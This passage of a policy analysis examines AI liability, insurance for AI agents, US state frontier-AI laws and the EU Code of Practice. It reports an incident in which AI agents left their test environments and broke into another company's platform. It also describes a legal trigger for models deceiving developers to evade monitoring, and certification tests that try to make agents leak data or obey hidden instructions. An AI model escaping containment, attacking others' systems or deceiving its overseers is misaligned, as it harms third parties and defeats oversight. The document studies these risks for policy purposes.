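Here p is the chance that the company's conduct causes a catastrophe, H is the harm the catastrophe would do, and q is the chance of a near miss that leads to a successful suit. Suppose a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. If q is 1 in 50, the award should be $5 billion. The company's expected payment is then also $100 million, which gives it a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

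The main objection is that nobody knows p. If p were 1 in a million, the right award would be $500 million, and expert estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of ten. A jury might also choose a number because it disliked the defendant. Weil's supporters can answer that courts now effectively treat p as zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one.

Existing law would block most of such an award anyway. Punitive damages normally require malice or reckless disregard, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the near miss did $20 million of damage, punitive damages of nine times that would be $180 million. With a 1 in 50 chance of having to pay them, the company's expected punitive damages would be $3.6 million, for a risk worth $100 million.

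Weil's proposal would also reward companies for avoiding near misses, which is not always the same as avoiding catastrophes. A developer could respond by making its agents safer, or by fixing only the small failures that are likely to lead to lawsuits. It could also try to conceal incidents, which would be easier if an agent escaped inside the developer's own network than if it attacked someone else's.

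## Insurers and the controls they ask for

A company that worries about lawsuits can pay an insurer to cover part of the damages. The insurer loses money when its customer is careless, so it has a reason to ask for precautions. It asks on its application form which controls the company has. An underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover and on what terms, uses the answers to set the premium. The policy can exclude some kinds of loss or make payment conditional on a control staying in place. The insurer may also inspect the company or test its product before offering cover.

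### When a discount pays for a control

In an invented example, a firm faces a 4% chance each year of a break-in that would cost $1 million. Its insurer charges a premium of $30,000 a year and would pay $600,000 of the loss. Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, would halve the chance of a break-in and cost $15,000 a year.

| The firm's situation | Its own expected saving | Premium discount | Total | More than the $15,000 cost? |
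|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | $20,000 | none | $20,000 | Yes |
| Insured, no discount | $8,000 | none | $8,000 | No |
| Insured, 10% discount | $8,000 | $3,000 | $11,000 | No |
| Insured, 40% discount | $8,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 | Yes |

For an uninsured firm, the control avoids a 2% chance of losing $1 million, which is worth $20,000 a year. Once insured, the firm bears only $400,000 of the loss, so the control saves it $8,000 a year and the insurer $12,000. Because the control costs $15,000 a year, the insurer's discount has to exceed $7,000, about 23% of the premium, before the firm will install it. With a smaller discount, the insured firm skips a control it would have installed without insurance. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) cites several theoretical studies in which insurance lowers security across a whole network in this way, even though each user's costs fall.

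Refusing to cover firms that lack the control works better than offering a small discount. In the example, the firm would install the control to get cover, and would install it even if uninsured, because it would then bear the whole loss. But the firm could also look for another insurer that doesn't require the control. The insurer also needs a way to check that the control is in place, which is why *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) pairs minimum protection with audits and penalties.

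### Two decades of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from break-ins, data theft and similar attacks. In 2001 the security specialist Bruce Schneier predicted that premium discounts would steer companies towards more secure software. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* compared three early policies and found that all of them excluded losses caused by a failure to take reasonable steps to maintain and upgrade security. Insurers also refused to pay when a firm had not backed up its files.

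Later evidence was much less encouraging. For *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* (2019), Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance marketplace and reviewed other researchers' data.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Pricing formulas, from a study of 235 US regulatory filings | 45% ignored the applicant's information security |
| 44 application forms | Very basic questions about technical systems |
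| 24 application forms, compared with two security standards | Many skipped entire sections of the standards |
| Interviews with 15 insurance professionals in Sweden | Controls could earn discounts, but some insurers did not give them in practice |
| Interviews with nine Lloyd's underwriters | Discounts reflected an overall impression, and nobody could price a single control |

Woods and Moore concluded that most controls cost far more than they save in premiums. One underwriter told them "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs". They also found that the early exclusions for poor security had become rare. One insurer refused to pay Cottage Health because the company had left default settings and unpatched software in place, contrary to its application. The common reaction was that Cottage should have negotiated such terms out of the policy. In *On Cybersecurity Insurance*, Schneier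 called Woods and Moore's paper good and quoted its conclusion that cyber insurance was "a weak form of governance at present".

Competition explains much of this. Brokers, who find insurers for their clients, sent those clients to whichever insurer asked the fewest questions. Brokers also usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more by negotiating broader cover than a lower price. The payment card industry avoided this problem because its members enforce one joint security standard and can cut off a shop that ignores it. Insurers that agreed on such a standard would probably break competition law. Even the card standard had limited success, since after nearly every high-profile card theft, investigators found that the firm had not complied.

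Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023) spoke to 96 professionals, mostly in Britain, through 65 interviews and a workshop for *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*. They found that losses from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, had led insurers to raise the security standards a firm must meet to buy a policy, particularly for secure backups and multi-factor login. They think this may be making applicants adopt such controls sooner or more thoroughly. But some organisations could no longer buy suitable cover, in some cases because of their industry and regardless of their security. Insurers had also gained influence over only part of the economy, since 43% of UK businesses had any cyber cover in 2022.

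No one has proven that these demands reduced claims. Interviews and application forms can show that insurers ask for a control, but not whether firms that install it suffer fewer losses. A survey cited by Mott and colleagues found that 89% of recent ransomware victims had cyber insurance, against 70% of other organisations. Victims may have bought insurance after the attack, or criminals may have chosen insured targets because they expected those targets to pay.

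Insurers have more clearly influenced what happens after a break-in. *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, which draws on 29 interviews and 480 partnerships between insurers and response firms, found that insurers select these firms, negotiate their prices in advance and withhold future work from those that perform badly. An insurer can see what a response firm charges and how well it performs, but not which attacks a control prevented.

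### Policies that exclude AI

Most business insurance policies were written before AI agents existed and do not mention AI. They may still cover an AI loss because nothing excludes it, which insurers call "silent" cover. Aon, a large broker, says more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Insurers have begun to remove this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard wording most US commercial insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes their scope. Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some breaches of privacy.

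| Form | Losses excluded if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

The definition in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of form CG 40 48, includes any trained system "with the ability to create content or responses", with no exception for well-tested systems. A company with an excellent safety classifier therefore loses the same cover as a company with none, so v in the decision rule is zero. The exclusion can still encourage care because it returns the loss to the company, as with the uninsured firm in the example, but only if the company can afford to pay.

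Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes one from the insurer Berkley that applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. According to Insurance Journal, it also excludes claims over a customer's AI policies and procedures. Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* warns that, under an AI exclusion, a builder who used AI for even a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim connected to it.

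It is unclear how many policies now contain these terms. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, one of the largest US insurers, told a state regulator it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In October the broker Marsh told leading insurers that it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. The brokers who weakened security demands in cyber insurance may therefore also slow the spread of AI exclusions.

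By December, cyber policies had mostly kept their coverage. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) considers the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's platform. A victim's cyber policy would probably apply much as it would to an attack by a human hacker. The company that ran the agents is in a weaker position, because its cyber policy would not automatically cover an attack on someone else, and its professional liability policy would generally require a wrongful act by the company.

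### AIUC-1: a standard that comes with cover

Other insurers see AI coverage as a new product to sell. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, covers up to $50 million in losses from AI model errors. In November, Cowbell introduced a separate liability policy for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

The most direct link between insurance and safety measures is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up co-founded by a former Anthropic employee, launched it in 2025. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, counts 51 requirements across security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes a process that usually takes four to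 eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard.
2. AIUC helps the company fix what is missing.
3. AIUC tests the agent. For example, it tries to make the agent leak data, invent facts, use a tool without permission or obey hostile instructions hidden in its input.
4. An audit firm examines the evidence that the company meets the standard.

AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. In February 2026, the voice software company ElevenLabs became the first to offer an insurance policy backed by the standard, after testing with more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other scenarios, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). In August, Lovable, whose AI writes software mostly for people who cannot program, became the first certified coding platform.

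These tests check how an agent behaves, which is more than GSA's contract clause requires before a purchase. But AIUC profits from the result. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate, approves the auditors and sells the insurance. The customer chooses the auditor and the agent to be certified. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC approved as an auditor, so his account is not independent either.

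AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if certified agents failed. This is a real incentive, but its strength depends on how AIUC and the Lloyd's insurers behind it split each loss. Zeltser also notes that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and effects on society.

It is also unclear whether companies adopt the standard for the insurance. Stan describes Lovable's certification as a way to get past corporate purchasing departments, and Zeltser thinks customer demand is the clearest reason to seek certification, so a certificate without insurance might have sold almost as well.

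### Why insurers avoid shared failures

Insurers probably favour measures with claims data behind them, as their turn to backups and multi-factor login after ransomware losses suggests. AI insurers have little claims history, so they often use simulated tests instead, which lets them give credit for a measure before anyone has suffered a loss. But they may reward whatever is easiest to simulate. *Why haven't cyberinsurers exerted more pressure on companies* (Boing Boing, 2019) quotes Woods and Moore's fear that security scores would drift towards "what can be measured, not what is important".

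Insurers are also expected to withdraw where many customers could suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies use the same AI model and every loss comes from a fault that hits them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining one. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year.

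Aon's Kevin Kalinich also said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one widely used model, according to aicentral's account of a Financial Times report. Correlated losses don't fully explain why insurers are retreating from AI coverage, because the ISO forms also exclude isolated losses that insurers have long known how to handle, such as a chatbot defaming one person. Uncertainty about how courts will treat AI probably matters too.

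For the largest developers, the problem is the size of the possible losses. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that these companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports an AIUC estimate that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage, 2,000 times Munich Re's $50 million limit. Some in the industry dismiss such warnings as part of a campaign to sell AI policies. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, an insurer that covers $50 million has little financial reason to demand measures against the rest of the loss.

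Insurance could still influence executives personally. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, suggested that an insurer might sometimes cite a safety problem reported inside a company as grounds for denying its directors cover against lawsuits. Directors would then have a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting them.

### Compulsory cover and the nuclear model

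Governments could make insurance compulsory. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank, argued that security would improve at low cost if all of the roughly 100,000 US government contractors bought basic cyber insurance, which cost as little as $1,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require the leading developers they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC, which would stand to gain.

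Compulsory insurance would stop developers from taking risks they could never pay for, at least up to the required amount, but it would not make insurers scrutinize developers more closely. A firm that needs a policy only to satisfy the law has an incentive to choose the least demanding insurer, as buyers of cyber insurance did. If the law requires more cover than insurers are willing to offer, it bans developers who cannot get a policy, and insurers decide who may develop AI. An amount low enough for every developer to buy would be too small to matter much in a catastrophe.

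A state backstop would deal with the shortage of cover. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of large nuclear reactors to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to the excess, up to a legal limit on their liability. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the others' safety. Tran notes that states sometimes act as reinsurer of last resort for nuclear accidents, paying for losses above what private insurers cover.

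This arrangement fits AI less well. Dozens of reactor operators can share a large bill, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and a disaster might bankrupt the one responsible and badly weaken the others. A limit on liability also removes the financial reason to prevent losses above it. Tran questions whether taxpayers should support a private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good. Woods and Moore advised governments not to reinsure cyber risks until they saw a shortage of cover. Lewin-Smith, who has a commercial interest in selling insurance, gives an account that suggests the largest AI developers already face such a shortage.

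A government that covered the largest losses from AI would also have to take over the insurer's job of asking for precautions. For nuclear reactors, a federal regulator licenses each plant and keeps inspectors on site. The United States has no such regulator for AI, so government coverage alone would protect developers from the cost of a disaster without requiring them to do more to prevent it.

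## US state laws on frontier AI: from liability to disclosure and audit

The United States has no federal regulator for AI, so some state legislatures have passed their own rules for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. California's first attempt, SB 1047 of 2024, would have combined liability, audits, a shutdown capability and a ban on dangerous releases, but the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws.

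### From SB 1047 to three similar laws

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The developer of such a model had to write and publish a safety protocol, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and hire an outside auditor each year. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. If a violation caused harm, the state attorney general could sue for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation, or up to 30% for any later one.

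Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), he questioned whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on its actual risks. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a less strict successor. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The duties changed far more than the threshold, so the objection in the veto message does not explain why Newsom accepted the second bill.

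New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, without the ban. The legislatures of both states had approved a duty not to deploy such models, but neither governor signed that duty into law.

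The table compares these laws with Illinois's SB 315 of July 2026 and two California laws on auditors from September 2026. The SB 53 entries come from the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The Illinois entries come mainly from the engrossed bill, a late draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois penalties come from a vendor's summary, Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

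| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | None of its own | Yes | For auditors' employees |
| Independent audit | Yearly | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | Voluntary, with rules for auditors |
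| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ban on dangerous releases | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Auditor loses its registration |
| Claims for damages | State could bring them | No new claim | No new claim | No new claim | No new claim, but an audit counts as evidence |

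SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act and most of SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the state attorney general can enforce each law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models in all three states.

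### What developers have to disclose

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether its precautions are adequate and protects unreleased model weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

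The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its own precautions in a framework it must then follow, so vague wording is legally safer for the company than precise wording. A developer that promises three weeks of testing and releases the model after one breaks the law, but if it promises only "appropriate" testing, the attorney general will struggle to prove a breach. The penalty is also small for companies of this size. A developer that loses $20 million for each week of delay would save $40 million by skipping two weeks of promised tests, and would risk $1 million for that violation. Publicity may deter it more, because it must publish a reason within 30 days of any material change to its framework.

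SB 53 mostly wrote existing practice into law. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, so the law cannot explain why they first adopted them. It does make a framework harder to abandon quietly.

SB 53's duty to report incidents mostly covers those that have already caused harm. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer must report it only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result, or if the theft leads to a catastrophe. The same limit applies when a developer loses control of a model. A developer must report an incident before anyone is hurt only if a model deceives it to evade monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environments and broke into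 another company's platform. Nobody died, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under SB 53 only if the agents' conduct met the law's criteria for deception.

The whistleblower rules may produce better information. A developer cannot punish its safety staff for telling the attorney general about a serious danger or a breach of the law, and a large developer must also give them a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. A safety researcher who knows that a promised test never took place can report it, as an engineer can under the False Claims Act.

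The one deployment ban that Illinois enacted is procedural. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee.

### How SB 813 lost its protection from lawsuits

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025 to create a safe harbour from liability. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI systems, and a certificate would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct. Companies that used a certified system would also have been protected. The Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in the certified self-driving software it uses, sends the cars out anyway and kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer.

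A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency. The committee feared that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself. Trial lawyers argued that the shield was unnecessary because, if a certifier set good standards, a company could already tell a court that it had met them.

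McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. A claimant could rebut the presumption with admissible evidence that the developer had not. Anyone who sues for negligence has to produce such evidence anyway, so the presumption would have given developers much less protection than the immunity.

The signed law has neither. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A developer can show the jury its audit, but the claimant can still point out what the auditor missed. Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million in damages and an audit costs $5 million. The original certificate would have saved nearly all of the $40 million. Under the signed law, the audit pays for itself in court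 only if it lowers expected damages by at least an eighth.

Legislators also removed most of the bill's provisions for setting standards. The January 2026 version would have created a state commission to set them, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not understand every industry that uses AI. The final law instead requires an existing agency to write criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which no developer has to hire. McNerney still called it a landmark law that puts California in the lead while Washington is "unable or unwilling" to act (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

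Its companion, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone selling an audit of compliance with California's AI laws must first register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). But as of July 2026, California had never enacted a law requiring such an audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists four bills from 2025, including SB 53 and the chatbot law SB 243, that included an audit requirement in an early version but later lost it.

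### Why disclosure and audit survived

Disclosure laws require little expertise from the state. Enforcing a ban on dangerous releases would require judging the danger before any harm occurs, and no state agency has the staff to do that. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the state emergency management agency in Illinois. These agencies usually deal with earthquakes, floods and tornadoes, but they can check whether a developer has a framework and whether it filed a report on time. Audits let the state rely on outside experts paid by the developer.

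None of the later laws includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and capacity does not explain the omission. An official with no technical training could watch a developer switch a model off, and a company that hosts its own models can do so at little expense. Anthropic disabled two of its models worldwide within hours in June 2026. The requirement should therefore have done well on the four conditions from the first section. Developers that publish their weights had a particular reason to dislike it, because they cannot recall copies that others hold. SB 1047 exempted copies outside the developer's control, but the requirement was still part of an unpopular package.

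Free speech is a weaker explanation. US courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, so a ban on releasing a model might restrict speech. Courts are usually more lenient towards requirements to disclose plain facts about a product. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and similar content. Disclosure laws therefore carry some legal risk too, although a report on whether a model can help build a weapon is closer to a plain fact than an opinion about hate speech is.

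The threat of federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, also pushes states towards modest duties. If one large state forbids a release, it in effect decides for the whole country, which gives Congress a reason to intervene. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order came too late to explain the changes to SB 1047 and SB 53, though it may have influenced the final version of RAISE. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Illinois lets developers follow a federal standard instead of its own only if that standard requires equivalent audits.

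Industry support is the explanation for the Illinois audit bill's passage that best fits the record. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. In 2025 trade associations fought audit requirements in California, arguing that the auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no agreed standards. There were not many more auditors by May 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the Illinois bill, which passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk SLG. Illinois partly met the trade associations' objection by delaying the audits until 2028.

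Developers with frameworks already do most of what the three laws require, so a cynical reading is that they support rules that add little to their work. Anthropic's current position does not fit that reading. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a June 2026 essay, quoted by the Assembly committee, that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. This resembles the duty that lost SB 1047 the most support. Amodei was writing about national regulation, though, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

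Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* presents the audits as a safeguard "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". How much they prevent depends on what the auditor examines. Under the Illinois law, auditors check whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, and they assess the developer's internal controls. An auditor could therefore approve a company that follows a poor framework. Audits under SB 1047 would have been similar, but would also have covered compliance with the bill's ban on dangerous releases.

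### What an auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, defines a frontier AI audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from time-limited audits of particular systems at the first level to continuous checks at the fourth, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

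More access lets an auditor answer different questions, as these examples illustrate.

| The auditor has | It can find out | It may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents and an ordinary account | Whether promised reports exist and the released model refuses dangerous requests | What the company tested and left out |
| Unredacted reports, internal records and interviews | Whether promised tests took place and who approved the release | Records that staff altered or never made |
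| The model without its safety classifiers | What an attacker could do after getting past them | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |
| Weights, training records and continuous monitoring | Whether the model in use is the one that the company tested | Aims that current methods cannot detect |

Illinois auditors will have at least the access described in the second row. The developer must give them all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes. It may require them to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking, which protects trade secrets but makes findings harder to recheck later. It is less clear whether auditors can test the model themselves, because a developer could argue that a compliance audit needs only records. Anthropic's proposal for federal law is more specific and would give evaluators access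 to the developer's most capable models and leave them largely free to publish their concerns.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons. Officials can ask to see the report, but the engrossed bill lets the developer redact their copy too. Readers may therefore learn that the developer deviated from its framework but not how.

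### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois the developer hires and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the auditor still has a reason to please the developer, because it wants to be rehired. If it charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep the client for four more years, $8 million of future income depends on the developer's goodwill. Few companies build frontier models, so a dismissed auditor would struggle to replace the client.

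Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy for auditors' conflict of interest in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a two-year experiment on environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was typically higher. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some readings rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The result may only partly apply to AI audits, since a pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgment about a company's internal controls.

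California's AB 1405 deals with some of the same problems. Auditors may not review their own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone who held a responsible position in the audited area of the company in the previous 12 months. They must also state what they could not examine, which would expose a company that withheld access. But legislators dropped a rule in an earlier version that would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, so an auditor can start negotiating for one after finishing a favourable report. California's register will open a year after the Illinois audits begin, and AB 1405 covers only audits of compliance with California law.

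Two proposals go further in making auditors independent of developers. Anthropic has suggested that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that no auditor depends on a single developer for money. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have a national centre license auditors, receive their findings and suspend auditors that break its rules. Developers would still choose their auditors, but a lenient auditor would risk losing its licence.

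### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 also provides for external auditors, but it is voluntary. Its six signatories agreed in December to hire an auditor by the end of 2026. If they do, they will have one a year before Illinois requires its first audits.

The Illinois law may be one reason the signatories were willing to sign the accord. Large developers that must pay for audits starting in 2028 give up less by promising one now. A court could not enforce the accord against a signatory that chose a lenient auditor or ignored the auditor's advice.

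State law could still make the promise partly enforceable. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a large developer announced an independent safety audit that never took place, the state's attorney general could probably seek a penalty. The accord is unlikely to replace the audit Illinois requires, because Illinois accepts a federal standard only if that standard requires audits, and the accord is voluntary.

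## European product law and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

California, New York and Illinois wrote new statutes for frontier AI, while the European Union adapted a method it has used since the 1980s for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Its AI Act of 2024 applies this method to high-risk AI systems. General-purpose models fit the method badly, so their developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice instead. A separate directive lets people sue the makers of defective software that injures them.

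### Requirements, standards and presumptions

Under the European method, legislators set only essential requirements, for example that a toy for small children must have no parts that could choke them. Standards bodies, where industry experts do much of the drafting, then add details such as the size of a test cylinder that no part may fit inside. Once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". Inspectors must treat the product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer can choose another solution but has to prove that the product meets the essential requirements.

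In the decision rule, v is therefore higher for a measure in the standard than for an equally good one outside it. Computer makers with unusual designs had a similar problem under the Orange Book, though European law at least provides a way to earn credit for measures outside the standard.

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if, for example, it ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or controls a medical device. Its developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data, log events automatically, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and security. For most of the uses that the Act lists, developers assess their own compliance. Developers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, must use an outside assessor unless they have fully applied the relevant standards. Following the standards therefore reduces scrutiny, which is justified only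 if the standards are sound.

The Commission asked European standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Partly for this reason, legislators postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). These duties have therefore had little chance to change what developers build.

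### A code in place of standards

A general-purpose model has no fixed use against which to judge its safety, so the Act gives model developers separate duties. All developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

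No European standards for these duties existed, so independent experts drafted a code in a process with nearly 1,000 participants (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance until European standards take effect.

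*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page on the Code, promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission must also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not give a developer a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that a developer that does not sign has to show compliance by other means.

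### The safety and security chapter

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all model developers. The safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk. That chapter's main commitments leave much to the developer's judgment.

| Subject | What a signatory promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | To assess four named risks (mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and look for others | Which other risks are systemic |
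| Model evaluation | To test with state-of-the-art methods and try to draw out hidden abilities | Which tests are suitable |
| Release decision | To define levels of risk in advance and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | What counts as acceptable |
| External evaluators | To have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | Whom to appoint |
| Security | To protect unreleased weights from outside thieves and insiders | Which stronger attackers to plan for |
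| Model report | To give the Commission's AI Office its test results and its reasons for releasing the model | How to argue that the model is safe enough |
| Serious incidents | To report them within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type | Whether the model probably contributed |

The release commitment resembles the duty that governors rejected in California and New York, except that the developer sets the limit. The developer must still explain the limit to officials, who can question it, and must hold back or withdraw a model that exceeds it.

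External evaluators test the model itself, whereas the auditors that Illinois will require mainly check whether a developer followed its own framework. A developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Both exceptions are reasonable, since many releases are small upgrades and evaluators are scarce. But if the AI Office interprets "similarly safe" loosely, a run of small upgrades could add up to a large change without an external evaluation.

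The security commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

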